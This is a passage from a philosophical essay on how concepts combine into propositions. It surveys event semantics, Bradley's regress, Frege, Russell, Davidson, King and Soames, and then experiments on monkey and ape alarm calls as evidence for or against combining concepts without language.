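"x kills y" means that x does something that causes y to become dead. Under the exact definition of BECOME, y becomes dead in an event if y is not dead at the beginning and is dead at the end. In the grammar, DEAD is only a variable, and a concept from outside grammar supplies its value. This concept may well be a small theory. By about the age of ten, children understand that only living things die, that death is irreversible and that it involves the end of bodily functions, while younger children have trouble applying the concept to plants. The theory determines which things are dead, but only the result enters the derivation.

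Glanzberg regards the pet fish problem as separate, but his proposal suggests an answer to it. PET and FISH could each determine a set of animals, and "pet fish" could pick out the animals in both sets. The association with goldfish bowls would then come from general knowledge. Glanzberg claims only that concepts can determine such sets in favourable cases. SPORT may not be a favourable case, if people apply it to more things when it occurs in a longer phrase.

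### Pietroski's instructions

Pietroski accepts most of the event analysis but draws a different conclusion from it. In his view, the meaning of a word is an instruction to fetch a concept, and the meaning of a phrase is an instruction to join the fetched concepts by conjunction, without one concept filling a place in another. These concepts have one place each, like KILL(e), which applies to killings, and PREY(x), which applies to prey animals. To join these two, the mind first turns PREY(x) into a concept of events, ∃x[PATIENT(e, x) ∧ PREY(x)], which applies to events that happen to a prey animal. Conjoining this with KILL(e) gives a concept that applies to killings of prey.

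A child may start out with a two-place concept KILL(x, y), which relates killers to victims. Pietroski suggests that the child uses this concept to introduce the one-place KILL(e) when learning the verb, because language can combine only one-place concepts. According to a summary of his 2018 book in the University of Maryland's *World gets Semantics without Truth Values* (2018), words can also fetch two-place concepts, but phrases still build one-place concepts.

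His evidence comes from verbs and names that don't behave like labels for the concepts behind them. Selling involves a seller, a buyer, goods and a price. If "sell" had four places to fill, we would expect "Mrs White sold a knife Professor Plum ten dollars" to be good English and "Mrs White sold a knife" to seem incomplete. But the first isn't good English, and the second seems complete. "The prey was killed" leaves out the killer, which is easier to explain if the verb has no place for one. We understand what it is for one person to be between two others, but English has no verb "betwixt" that would let us say "Plum betwixted Scarlet White". Even names act like one-place concepts, as in "There were three Caesars at the party", where "Caesar" applies to anyone with that name.

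These examples support the idea that verbs contribute concepts of events, but they don't show that sentences lack truth conditions, since Davidson's own analysis also uses events. Pietroski therefore gives a separate account of the final step. In place of ∃e, he describes an operation that turns the concept of a past killing of the prey by a leopard into one that applies to everything if there was such a killing and to nothing if there wasn't. If there was, the new concept applies to the leopard, the river and last Tuesday. A second operation reverses this, producing a concept that applies to everything only if there was no such killing, and so allows for denial. Grammar could then produce a concept corresponding to a whole sentence without using truth values.

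A critic could object that a concept which applies to everything exactly when a leopard killed the prey is effectively a claim. This would be right if it were settled which events count as killings, which animals count as leopards and so on. Pietroski doubts that the concepts words give access to are settled in this way. People can use "The sky is blue" correctly at night, and what counts as blue in London may not count as blue in Tucson. Similarly, if an impala escaped a leopard and died of its wounds a week later, whether the leopard killed it may depend on what we count as killing. Pietroski (2020), in *Précis of Conjoining Meanings*, adds that a single word can give access to different concepts on different occasions.

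He also doubts that the events themselves always exist. When a school and a church face each other, "The school faces the church" and "The church faces the school" are both true. Each sentence implies a facing with a single facer, so there would have to be two facings, and it is hard to believe that the world contains both. In *Framing Event Variables*, Pietroski presents a similar difficulty with chases. Alvin chases Theodore gleefully but not skilfully, while Theodore chases Alvin skilfully but without glee. If they are chasing each other round a tree, there seems to be only one event, yet it would have to be both gleeful and not gleeful.

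Pietroski concludes that language provides only a sketch of a judgement. Other mental systems have to sharpen the concepts, add information from the context and build something that a person can evaluate as true or false. Defenders of truth conditions can put some of this extra information into the sentence as hidden variables, such as a variable for place in "It is raining". Pietroski grants that some hidden variables exist but thinks there are too few to cover every way truth depends on context. Glanzberg (2020), in *But Without …?*, follows Pietroski in linking meanings to concepts but tries to keep some room for truth conditions.

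### Hinzen's case for grammar

Hinzen argues that truth arises within grammar, with no further system needed. His formula is "concept + grammar = reference". The concept DOG by itself doesn't determine whether someone means dog meat, dogs in general or a particular dog. The reference becomes more specific from "I ate dog" to "I ate dogs", "I ate a dog", "I ate the dog" and "I ate this dog", although "dog" contributes the same concept each time. Tense does something similar for events by relating them to the moment of speech. Hinzen recognises that the occasion of speaking also contributes, since "the dog" picks out a particular animal only at a given time and place.

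He rejects the idea that concepts combine directly, as they seem to do when one function applies to another. In "kill the dog", the verb combines with "the dog" rather than with DOG, and the subject combines with a tensed verb. He also objects that we can't explain how "John sleeps" comes to express a proposition by defining "sleeps" as the function that turns John into the proposition that John sleeps. Similarly, the definition of KILL shows how the truth value of the whole depends on the killer and the victim, but not how a mind comes to represent one as having killed the other.

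According to Hinzen, combining concepts yields a truth value only in a main clause. On his view, "a leopard killed the prey" has a truth value when it stands alone, but not when it is embedded in "The guide thinks that a leopard killed the prey". But if the guide is mistaken, what he thinks is false, so the embedded clause must already give a truth condition. It lacks only the speaker's commitment, so Hinzen's main-clause requirement fits assertion better than it fits truth-evaluability.

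Hinzen's main evidence is the close match between grammar and truth. "Mary smiles" and "Mary's smile" can apply to the same situation, but only the first is true or false. He also expects disorders of thought and grammar to occur together. Psychiatrists diagnose formal thought disorder in schizophrenia partly from abnormal speech, and he predicts that patients' changes in thinking will correspond to particular changes in grammar. People with agrammatic aphasia, who struggle to produce grammatical sentences, are a difficulty for him because he accepts that their thinking remains rational. He can say that they have lost the means of expressing grammar rather than grammar itself, but then the case gives his theory little support.

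Pietroski and Hinzen disagree about whether a complete sentence is enough for truth. Hinzen admits that grammar and a second system might produce truth together, but considers this uneconomical if grammar can do so alone. The match between sentences and truth doesn't settle the matter, because Pietroski would also expect people to reach judgements through sentences rather than noun phrases. The example "The sky is blue" seems to favour Pietroski, because its grammar is the same in London and Tucson and so can't explain why different shades of blue make it true.

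### The reply from the language of thought

Fodor and other defenders of a language of thought hold that concepts can combine into complete claims without words. On their view, the formula for the leopard could describe a mental sentence in a creature that has never spoken. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that thought without words is generally systematic, meaning roughly that creatures able to think one claim can also think its rearrangements. They considered this about as secure as any empirical premise in the field.

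Hinzen answers that chimpanzees plainly don't have thoughts like ours that they merely can't express. He adds that a language of thought would have to repeat the distinctions grammar already makes, such as those between subject and predicate or between referring to a thing and describing it, so any claim about its structure would really be a claim about grammar. A defender of the language of thought can accept the resemblance but argue that grammar gets these distinctions from thought. If people developed grammar to express thoughts that already had agents, patients and times, we would expect grammar to mark those distinctions.

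The defender has an easier task against Pietroski. Mental sentences could be precise even if words are imprecise instructions, and Pietroski says that the further work ends in sentences of a mental language. He also assumes that many animals can combine a concept of an individual with a concept such as ARRIVED(x) without words. But he doubts that this always yields something true or false, because an animal's concepts might belong to separate systems and so not be logically related.

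The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that infants appear to distinguish and count events before they can speak. If so, a concept like KILL(e) need not depend on grammar. But the claim that a leopard killed the prey also requires keeping track of who killed whom, and an infant could count killings without doing that.

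## What makes a proposition more than its parts

The formula for "A leopard killed the prey" is a row of symbols that has a truth condition because logicians have agreed how to read it. Under other rules, the same row could mean that the prey killed a leopard. A proposition can't get its truth condition from such an agreement, because the proposition is what readers take the symbols to mean. So if a proposition consists of the concepts LEOPARD, KILL and PREY, what distinguishes it from a list of the three?

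Bertrand Russell gave this problem, the unity of the proposition, its best-known statement in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). In a passage quoted in Soames's *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can’t be Correct* (2023), Russell breaks down the proposition that A differs from B into A, difference and B, and finds that these three side by side do not make up the proposition. He then adds the relations in which difference stands to A and to B, but this only lengthens the list, just as adding KILLER and VICTIM to LEOPARD, KILL and PREY did.

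Russell and Frege both had to explain why a proposition is more than a collection of its parts, but they disagreed about what the parts are. In their exchange about Mont Blanc, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), Frege held that a thought about the mountain contains only a sense, while Russell insisted that it contains the mountain itself. So the proposition that leopard A killed animal 1 contains two animals according to Russell, and two ways of thinking about them according to Frege.

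The philosopher Jeffrey King separates the question of how a proposition's parts are combined from the question of how the result comes to have a truth condition. The first can be easy to answer. The ordered triple ⟨leopard A, killing, animal 1⟩ is a single thing, distinct from ⟨animal 1, killing, leopard A⟩. But neither triple is true or false until someone decides which position stands for the killer. For this reason Soames considers the second question the only real one. He writes down eight set-theoretic structures that could each model the proposition that identity is different from difference, and finds it absurd to ask which of them is the proposition. A reviewer of King's *The Nature and Structure of Content* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* isn't much troubled by having several equally good triples to choose from. Even with only one candidate, though, we would still need to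 know why it was true or false.

### Bradley's regress

The British idealist F. H. Bradley published his regress in *Appearance and Reality* (1893). He was writing about things and their qualities, and his example was a lump of sugar, which is white, sweet and hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley’s Regress* (2017), Leibniz had written down a very similar argument in December 1676. Applied to the leopard, it runs as follows:

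1. LEOPARD, KILL and PREY are only a list, so we add a relation, LINK 1, to join them.
2. LEOPARD, KILL, PREY and LINK 1 are also only a list, so we add LINK 2 to join LINK 1 to the rest.
3. The five items are still only a list, so we add LINK 3, and so on.

If each step adds an item to join the others, after a hundred steps there are 103 items, and none of them are joined. This regress shows that whatever joins the parts can't be another item that itself needs joining.

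Bradley's regress doesn't show that combination is impossible unless a relation distinct from the things it relates needs a further relation to connect it to them, and Bradley gave no argument for that premise. C. D. Broad complained that Bradley treated a relation like a piece of string, which needs glue at both ends to hold two objects together, and then more glue to hold the glue. But if a leopard is two metres from another animal, nothing has to fasten the distance to the animals.

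Bradley also considered relations that are based in the things they relate. He thought each thing would then need one part to make it different from the other and another to unite them, and that these parts would need further parts for the same reason. He did not explain why the whole thing couldn't do both.

An endless series can also be harmless. If leopard A killed animal 1, it is true that it did, true that this is true, and so on forever, but the killing doesn't depend on any of the later truths. David Armstrong suggested that a series of links might be harmless in the same way, with the first link joining the parts and the others following automatically. But anyone who accepts this has already accepted that a link can join things without a second link.

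### Frege's incomplete concepts

Frege avoided the regress by denying that the parts are all of one sort. He wrote that "not all parts of a thought can be complete" and that at least one must be unsaturated. KILL has two empty places, so it can combine with two complete senses without a further link. Two complete senses can't combine on their own, so a pair of names does not make a claim.

Soames finds Frege's distinction between complete and incomplete senses more of a metaphor than an explanation. We understand how a peg fits a hole in a board, but not what a hole in a sense would be. Frege argued for the distinction by pointing out that if we replace a sentence's predicate with a name, the words no longer form a sentence. Soames replies that the replacement also changes the grammar, which may be why the sentence fails.

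Frege held that a name can stand only for something complete, and he counted phrases such as "the concept *horse*" as names. He therefore accepted that the concept *horse* is not a concept. By the same reasoning, the sentence "The concept KILL is incomplete" isn't about an incomplete concept, because its subject is a name. Frege apparently can't state his own theory, which Soames calls self-refuting.

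Frege blamed the awkwardness of language and asked his readers not to take his wording too literally. Later defenders have a better reply. They use the incomplete expression instead of naming what it stands for. "There is something that leopard A did to animal 1, namely kill it" generalises about what leopard A did without turning "kill" into a name. Similarly, in the derivation of "A leopard killed the prey", SOME took LEOPARD as an input without naming it. This reply may save Frege from contradiction, but it doesn't explain what an empty place is.

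### Russell's two theories

Russell distrusted the idea that a proposition could have parts nobody could talk about. In 1903 he held that a relation such as killing can occur in two ways. On a list it is one more item, but in a proposition it actually relates the killer to the victim and so unites the parts into a proposition.

False propositions are a problem for the idea that a relation holds a proposition together by actually relating its parts. A ranger may believe that leopard B killed animal 2 when the only killing in the reserve was of animal 1 by leopard A. If killing held the ranger's proposition together by actually relating B to 2, then B would have killed 2, and the proposition would be true. It seems to follow that there are no false propositions.

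The logician Edward Zalta, whose own view is similar, replies that leopard B occupies a place in the relation of killing whether or not it killed anything, and that the truth or falsity of the resulting proposition is a basic fact. This allows for false propositions, but it means that occupying a place in killing is different from killing, and we need to know what it is.

Russell's idea works better for facts, since there are no false facts. In a 1910 reply to Bradley, reproduced in *Notes to Bradley's Regress* (Perovic 2025), he wrote that a complex differs from a collection because one of its constituents is a relation that actually relates the others. Bradley asked how such a relation differs from one that does not relate them, and Russell thought there was nothing more to explain.

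By then Russell had stopped treating judgement as a relation to a proposition. On his multiple-relation theory, judging relates a person to several separate items at once. If the ranger judges that leopard B killed animal 2, then:

JUDGES(ranger, leopard B, killing, animal 2)

The ranger's judgement is true if there is a fact of leopard B killing animal 2, and false if there isn't. The two animals and the relation of killing exist either way, so he can judge falsely without there being a false proposition for him to judge.

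In 1913 Ludwig Wittgenstein, then Russell's student, objected that a correct theory of judgement must make it impossible to judge nonsense. Nothing in Russell's formula prevents us from replacing killing with animal 1. The ranger would then judge that leopard B animal-1s animal 2, which nobody can judge. Russell could have required one item to be a relation of a suitable kind. But then he would have had to explain what makes the items suitable for a claim, and he had hoped that the act of judging would explain how they form one. In a book he was writing that year, he added the claim's general form, *something has some relation to something*, as a further item related to the judge. The form looks like another item on the list, and Russell abandoned the book.

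Scholars disagree about exactly what Wittgenstein's objection was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate obscure and cites Peter Hanks for the interpretation that connects the objection with the unity of the proposition. On any interpretation, the objection makes it hard to believe that a person judges just by being related to several items, but it is less damaging to the idea that the person does something with them.

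### Davidson on whole sentences

In *Truth and Predication* (2005), published after his death, Davidson traced the whole difficulty to the assumption that the word "killed" must contribute an entity to the sentence. Whether we call the entity a property, a relation or a concept, it is one more thing to be joined to the others. He proposed to start from sentences, which are already true or false, and to describe words by their contribution to the truth of sentences. The method comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, and for the reserve it needs rules like these:

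- "Leopard A" refers to leopard A, and "animal 1" refers to animal 1.
- "Killed" is true of x and y, in that order, if and only if x killed y.
- A sentence made up of a name, "killed" and a second name is true if and only if "killed" is true of what the first name refers to and what the second refers to, in that order.

Together the rules imply that "Leopard A killed animal 1" is true if and only if leopard A killed animal 1. They do not mention an entity called killing, so there is nothing for a further link to join.

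A critic can object that the second rule, like the function for KILL, uses the word "killed". Someone who doesn't see how a predicate helps to make a claim will learn nothing from a rule that contains one, and the third rule assumes that the three expressions form a sentence. Davidson would have replied that whole sentences are the right thing to assume. He regarded truth as too basic to define, and he tested theories of this kind against the behaviour of speakers. If rangers accept "Leopard A killed animal 1" when A has killed 1, and reject it when 1 has killed A, their responses are evidence of what "killed" and the order of the names each contribute. Because we work out these contributions from whole sentences, we don't need to find something to join them.

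Davidson's answer explains well why "killed" isn't just another name. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he often conflated the problem about sentences with the problem of how things have properties. His answer also concerns people who speak a language, so it would need extending to cover a girl who silently wonders about a leopard, if her thoughts are not in words.

### King on syntax

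King agrees that speakers are responsible for truth conditions, but he still holds that propositions exist and have parts. He starts from the sentence "Michael swims". English speakers take the grammatical relation between its two words to ascribe swimming to Michael. But in another language, the same words in the same arrangement could be true if and only if Michael did *not* swim.

Because the sentence "Michael swims" exists, Michael and swimming are also indirectly related. There is a language in which a word for Michael and a word for swimming stand in a grammatical relation that speakers use to ascribe swimming to Michael. King identifies the proposition that Michael swims with this fact. The fact holds whether or not Michael swims, so false propositions are as easy to explain as true ones. The German sentence "Michael schwimmt" is another instance of the same general fact, so German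 and English speakers can grasp one proposition through different words.

The fact has a truth condition because of how speakers interpret it. When they understand the sentence, they combine the meanings of its words once, as its grammar directs, and King thinks this also settles how they interpret the proposition.

He admits that he explains the unity of propositions by the unity of facts, which he leaves unexplained. He counts this as progress because everyone who believes that things have properties and stand in relations needs facts anyway, which leaves one kind of unity to explain instead of two.

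It is harder to accept that propositions depend on language. If they do, there would be no proposition that leopard A killed animal 1 if nobody had ever had a sentence for it, and there would have been no propositions to believe before the first languages. A defender can reply that a proposition that exists now may be true of a time before it existed, so it can be true now that leopards killed their prey long before anyone spoke. Thinkers without language remain a problem, though the defender could credit them with some forerunner of belief or look for King's grammatical relations in a mental language like Fodor's.

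### Predication as an act

Soames thinks Frege and Russell looked for unity in the wrong place. He argues that people predicate properties of things, for instance when they see an object as red or think of it as red, and that properties, sets and trees don't. In his view, the proposition that the object is red is a *type* of event or act that occurs whenever someone predicates redness of it. The proposition that leopard A killed animal 1 would be the type in which someone predicates killing of A and 1, in that order. Hanks holds a similar view, except that for him predicating already involves commitment.

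This account explains what the list lacks. The girl who has all the concepts but has never connected them has not performed the act. The account also allows for propositions nobody has ever thought of, because a type of act can exist even if nobody has performed it.

King objects that a type of act doesn't do what people do when they perform it. The type *hitting Alan* does not hit Alan, so King sees no reason why the type *predicating redness of the object* should represent the object as red. In a later version of his theory, Soames replies that the type represents only in a derived sense. Just as we call an act intelligent because someone who performs it acts intelligently, an act represents an object as red because someone who performs it represents the object as red.

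King also notices that what we say about propositions often sounds wrong when said about acts, and vice versa. If Vicky has just entertained the proposition that arithmetic is incomplete if consistent, it is bizarre to say "What just happened was proved by Gödel", or to say that what Gödel proved happened twice today. Hanks thinks that acts can be true, because we say that somebody "truly stated" something. But this may only mean that what the person stated was true, so King has the better linguistic evidence. His examples count against identifying the proposition with the act, but they count less against the weaker claim that people's acts explain how thoughts come to have truth conditions.

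A difficulty for the weaker claim is that Soames treats predication as primitive. If predicating killing of A and 1 just is representing A as having killed 1, then he has named what the list lacks without explaining it. King also doubts that seeing something as red, thinking of it as red and understanding a sentence about it all involve the same act. Soames can answer that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that it is better to stop at minds than at sets, because we already know that minds can represent things and have no sign that sets do.

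### Propositions without parts

If propositions have no parts, nothing needs to hold them together. Many philosophers and linguists have identified a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Suppose that worlds differ only in which of the two leopards killed which of the two prey animals. Each of the four possible killings either happened or did not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 worlds. The proposition that leopard A killed animal 1 is the set of the eight worlds in which it did. The members of this set are whole worlds, so neither KILL nor any leopard is among them.

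King and Soames accept that this answers the question about joining but argue that the question about truth remains. Why is the set true if the actual world is inside it, and not if the actual world is outside it? We could use the same set to claim that the actual world is inside it or that it is outside. Some versions of the theory use a function that gives each world one of two values, and Robert Stalnaker, a leading defender, wrote that it doesn't matter what the values are as long as there are two. King suggests using Los Angeles and New York as the values. If a function assigns Los Angeles to a world, we can't tell from this whether the proposition is true there.

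A defender of the view that propositions are sets of possible worlds can reply that the sets don't have to represent anything. Speaks (2012), in *Representation and structure in the theory of propositions*, questions whether propositions are representational at all. Theorists can use the sets to classify states of mind, much as zoologists use numbers to classify leopards by weight, even though numbers have no weight. On this view, a person's state of mind represents the world, and the set contains the possibilities that state leaves open.

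If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, an inventory of the ranger's concepts still doesn't settle which set captures his thought. With 16 worlds, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets. For Stalnaker, which set is the right one depends partly on what the thinker is disposed to do. Roughly, someone who believes a proposition tends to act in ways that would get them what they want if it were true. On such a view, a thinker has to distinguish some possibilities from others, but might do so without combining any concepts, perhaps by using something like a map.

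Sets of worlds also can't distinguish propositions that share a truth condition, such as the earlier claims about sisters and brothers. Since every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, the theory implies that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number. Defenders have tried to make this consequence easier to accept, but they haven't convinced most of their critics.

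Another proposal identifies propositions with properties of worlds, such as the property of being a world where leopard A killed animal 1. A proposition is then true if the world has that property. King replies that a property may be true *of* a world but isn't itself true, just as LEOPARD is true of leopards without being true. He adds that the proposal reverses the order of explanation, because how a world is explains why a proposition is true at it, not the other way around.

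Some philosophers deny that propositions have parts and decline to reduce them to anything else. Trenton Merricks holds that propositions represent the world by their nature and that nothing explains why. George Bealer also thinks they are simple, but he associates each with a tree that shows how to obtain it by applying logical operations to things and properties. McGlone accepts that propositions have parts but explains a proposition's structure by its truth condition, and he takes it to be a brute fact that the proposition has that condition. King finds primitive truth conditions mysterious, but those who accept them can reply that his own account leaves the unity of facts unexplained. Even if they are right about propositions, they still need to explain how the girl with LEOPARD, KILL and PREY comes to grasp one proposition rather than another.

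### Structure, act and use

Philosophers disagree about what the girl needs in order to wonder whether leopard A killed animal 1. On Frege's view, she must grasp a structure in which two senses fill the places of a third. King also requires a structure, that of a sentence, and a settled way of interpreting it. For Soames and Hanks, she must perform an act of predication. Russell's later theory also requires an act, but that act is judging, which goes further than wondering. Davidson would look for her thought in her use of sentences, and Stalnaker in how her state of mind would guide her actions.

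A structure of concepts doesn't amount to a proposition unless the thinker uses it in a certain way. Two people could store the same triple, ⟨leopard A, killing, animal 1⟩, while one takes the first item to be the killer and the other takes it to be the victim. If both believe what they have stored, one will conclude that animal 1 is dead and the other that leopard A is. An act of predication would also have to affect what a person concludes in ways like this, or nobody could tell which act the person had performed.

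How a thought is used must depend on something inside the thinker. If the girl draws one conclusion from the thought that A killed 1 and another from the thought that 1 killed A, something in her must differ between the two thoughts. A list of her concepts would leave out this difference, because both thoughts contain the same concepts. Evidence that a creature has combined its concepts should therefore show that it acts differently when the killer and the victim change places, and ideally also identify the internal difference that causes this.

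## Animals that have concepts: do they combine them?

Some monkeys that live among leopards call out when they see one. If a monkey has the concept LEOPARD but never combines it with anything, it is an example of a mind with concepts and no claims. If it does combine its concepts, then combining concepts doesn't require words. Researchers can't ask a monkey what it thinks, so they play it recorded calls and watch what it does.

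### The vervet experiments

In 1967 Tom Struhsaker described how vervets, small African monkeys, give different-sounding alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. In the wild a call usually comes with a predator and a frightened caller, so a listener may be reacting to what it sees rather than to the call. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested vervets in Amboseli, Kenya, without either present. They hid loudspeakers and played equal numbers of leopard, eagle and snake calls, according to The Prancing Papio's blog account of the experiment, *The Semantics of Vervet Monkey Alarm Calls* (2011). *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) reports that the monkeys ran into trees for leopard calls, looked up for eagle calls and looked down for snake calls. Isbell and Bidner (2016) add that vervets already in the trees often moved quickly down from the canopy when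 they heard an eagle call. They also note that vervets on the ground often stood on two legs after a snake call and searched the ground around them.

Decades later, Julia Fischer and her colleagues measured how different the original recordings were. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) reports that a statistical classifier matched 98.7% of the females' alarm calls to the right predator. Accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers added similar calls that females had given during fights. Males bark in much the same way at leopards and at rival groups, so a listener can't always tell from the sound alone what has happened.

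In *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, Ducheminsky (2013) reported the first repeat of the Amboseli experiment on vervets, using two groups in South Africa. Of the 154 animals whose responses he scored, 22 took evasive action that suited the predator, 18 took evasive action that didn't, and 114 took none. Most often they just looked towards the loudspeaker. He thinks distance may explain the difference from Amboseli, where the vervets were only about 15 metres from the loudspeaker. His groups were larger and more spread out, and animals further from a call were less likely to flee. His site also had no leopards, although caracals and jackals hunted the monkeys there. His results don't refute the original finding for nearby listeners, but they make it unlikely that each call simply triggers its own escape response.

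Other experiments tested whether monkeys respond to what a call stands for or only to its sound. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes one in which a vervet repeatedly heard one individual's leopard call with no leopard nearby and soon stopped responding. When she then heard the same individual's eagle call, she responded strongly. But vervets also have two very different calls for a neighbouring group, a trill and a harsher "chutter", and a monkey who had stopped responding to one largely ignored the other.

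Zuberbühler (2005), in *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage*, reports a similar test on Diana monkeys in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. A group heard a male's alarm call and then, after five minutes of silence, the sounds of a predator. Eagle shrieks normally cause the females to give many eagle alarm calls. They gave few if the earlier call had been an eagle alarm, but many if it had been a leopard alarm. The effect was the same when the first call came from Campbell's monkeys, whose calls sound quite different. To check whether callers were reacting only to the degree of danger, Zuberbühler had also varied the loudspeaker's distance between about 25 and 75 metres and its height between about 2 and 30 metres. With five to seven groups in each condition, the type of predator still determined which call the monkeys gave.

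### What a leopard call expresses

These experiments are good evidence that some monkeys have a concept much like LEOPARD, but they leave open what a leopard call expresses. The call may be a label, like the noun "leopard", which would explain why monkeys group calls by what they stand for. But a label alone gives a listener no reason to run. A vervet that climbs a tree when it hears the call has taken it to be about that place and time.

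On another interpretation, the call is a whole sentence, roughly "There is a leopard here now". Context supplies the time and place, as when a person shouts "Fire!" Such a call could be false, and Ducheminsky says the vervets that stopped responding had learned to ignore a monkey that cries wolf.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that signals like this both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her examples include the call a hen gives when she finds food, which means both that there is food and that her chicks should come and eat it. The chicks don't need to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat. A leopard call would mean both that a leopard is near and that listeners should get to safety, without having a separate part for each meaning.

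Millikan derives the truth condition from what the signal is for. Running from leopard calls has helped vervets survive because there was often a leopard nearby when they ran. The response serves this purpose only when a leopard is present, so a call given without one is false, whether or not the caller intends to tell anyone anything.

Fischer reads much less into primate calls. She argues that they have only what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, in the way that smoke means fire. Smoke from a stage machine isn't false, even though there is no fire. Animals can also learn from a call without sharing a code with the caller. Hornbills respond to Diana monkeys' eagle calls, which warn of a danger to hornbills too, but ignore the monkeys' leopard calls. Fischer's team flew a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets. The monkeys had never met a drone, but they gave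 calls much like vervet eagle calls. When the researchers later played only the sound of the drone, the monkeys scanned the sky. They had learned what the sound meant almost at once, even though a drone isn't trying to communicate.

The drone experiment is a good reason not to compare calls with words, but it doesn't show that nothing in the monkey's mind is true or false. A monkey that scans an empty sky because it expects a drone there is mistaken, whether or not the sound itself can be true or false. The content that can be true or false may be in the listener's mind rather than in the signal.

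It is harder to say exactly what that content is. Infant vervets give eagle calls to pigeons and even to falling leaves, which is a mistake if the call means "eagle" but correct if it means "something in the air". Schlenker, Chemla and colleagues (2016), in *Formal monkey linguistics*, point out that the call's meaning might narrow as the infant grows up, or might stay broad while the infant learns which flying things are worth a warning. Millikan's theory favours "eagle", or at least "dangerous bird", since hiding from a leaf has no benefit. According to Zuberbühler, males' alarm calls also signal to the leopard that the monkeys have seen it and that hunting is pointless, so these calls may not have a single translation.

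The label interpretation is the least convincing, because it leaves out the reference to here and now that explains the response. But a call that means "There is a leopard here now" needs only one lexical concept, so it is not evidence that the caller has combined LEOPARD with KILL or PREY.

### Truth conditions for sequences of calls

Monkeys often give several calls in a row, which might be where combination begins. Schlenker and colleagues, a team of linguists and primatologists, apply formal semantics to these sequences. They call a sequence between two long pauses a "sentence" and count it as true in situations where the monkeys would use it. They stress that this terminology does not imply any similarity to human grammar.

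Male Campbell's monkeys have a call that researchers write as *krak*. In the Taï forest they use it mainly for leopards, but on Tiwai Island, where there have been no leopards for decades, they use it as a general alarm. The two populations might have different dialects. Schlenker and colleagues suggest instead that *krak* is a general alarm in both places and that listeners compare it with the calls the monkey could have given:

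- *krak*: there is a disturbance
- *hok*: there is a disturbance that is not on the ground
- *krak-oo*: there is a mild disturbance

A listener who hears *krak* can infer that neither of the more specific calls applied, and therefore that there is a serious disturbance on the ground. In Taï, that is likely to be a leopard. People make the same kind of inference when they take "some" to mean "not all".

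For nearly all the sequences they studied, the researchers need only one rule of combination: a sequence is true if every call in it is true. Under this rule, changing the order of the calls does not change the truth condition, but listeners can still learn something from the order. Putty-nosed monkeys have a general alarm, *pyow*, and another call, *hack*, that they usually give to eagles. A few pyows followed by a few hacks cause the group to move off, a response that seems unrelated to either call. The researchers propose that monkeys give calls about threats early in a sequence, so a listener can infer from late hacks that no eagle is attacking.

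If this analysis is right, a sequence of calls is a list of complete claims. The sequence has a truth condition because each call already has one, whereas the concepts LEOPARD, KILL and PREY have none individually. The rule that joins the claims could not distinguish a killer from a victim. The suffix *-oo* is a better candidate for combination within a claim because it seems to weaken any call it follows, but it does not assign roles either.

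Two studies from 2025 found richer combinations in apes. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded about 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos, noting more than 300 features of the situation each time. They used these features to estimate what each call meant and compared the results with the meanings of pairs. In four types of pair, the meaning depended on the meanings of both calls. In three of these, one call modified the other, much as "bad" in "bad hunter" describes the person's hunting rather than the person. Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues analysed 4,323 utterances from 53 wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest. Among 16 pairs of calls, they found some that added the two meanings together, some in which one call made the other more specific, and some with a new meaning that neither call suggested.

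These studies give the best reasons so far to think that apes do more than string warnings together. But the evidence for what the calls mean comes mainly from the circumstances in which apes make them, and "bad hunter" is still a concept, not a claim. Neither study reports apes combining two calls in a way that distinguishes Anna threatening Bea from Bea threatening Anna.

### Who threatened whom

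Baboons don't produce such combinations either, but they may hear them. Female baboons inherit ranks close to their mothers', so all of family A outranks all of family B, which outranks all of family C. Baboons give threat-grunts only to lower-ranking baboons, and only the lower-ranking one answers with a fear-bark or scream. Each baboon also has a recognisable voice. An experimenter can therefore simulate an encounter that never took place by playing one female's grunt and then another's bark from a hidden loudspeaker.

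*Primate social knowledge and the origins of language* (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2007) describes several such experiments on a group of about 80 baboons in Botswana, including 20 to 25 adult females. The table shows example sequences from two of the experiments, with letters for families and numbers for rank within the family.

| Experiment | Calls played | Fits the ranks? | Listeners' response |
|---|---|---|---|
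| 1995 | B2 grunts, C3 fear-barks | yes | shorter look |
| 1995 | C3 grunts, B2 fear-barks | no | longer look |
| 1995 | C3 grunts, A1 grunts, B2 fear-barks | yes, if B2 is afraid of A1 | shorter look |
| 2003 | B1 threat-grunts, B3 screams | yes | weak |
| 2003 | B3 threat-grunts, B1 screams | no, within one family | weak |
| 2003 | C3 threat-grunts, B1 screams | no, between families | strong |

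The first two sequences contain the same two baboons and the same two kinds of call, with the roles swapped. A test of combination needs this comparison, and the listeners responded differently to the two sequences whatever their own rank. Thore Bergman, who led the 2003 study, told Scientific American that a baboon pauses and looks, as a person might when hearing something hard to believe.

Seyfarth and Cheney conclude that baboons have propositional knowledge. In their example, a listener has separate concepts of Sylvia, Hannah, threat-grunts and screams, and combines them into the thought that Sylvia is threatening Hannah and making her scream. They think our ancestors had such a language of thought long before anyone spoke.

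A sceptic can explain the 1995 results without assuming that the baboons thought about threats. C3's grunt sounds different from B2's grunt, so the two reversed sequences share no sounds. A baboon that had often heard B2's grunt followed by C3's bark, and never C3's grunt followed by B2's bark, might look longer at the unfamiliar pair. The sequence with A1 doesn't rule this out, because it contains the familiar pair of A1's grunt and B2's bark.

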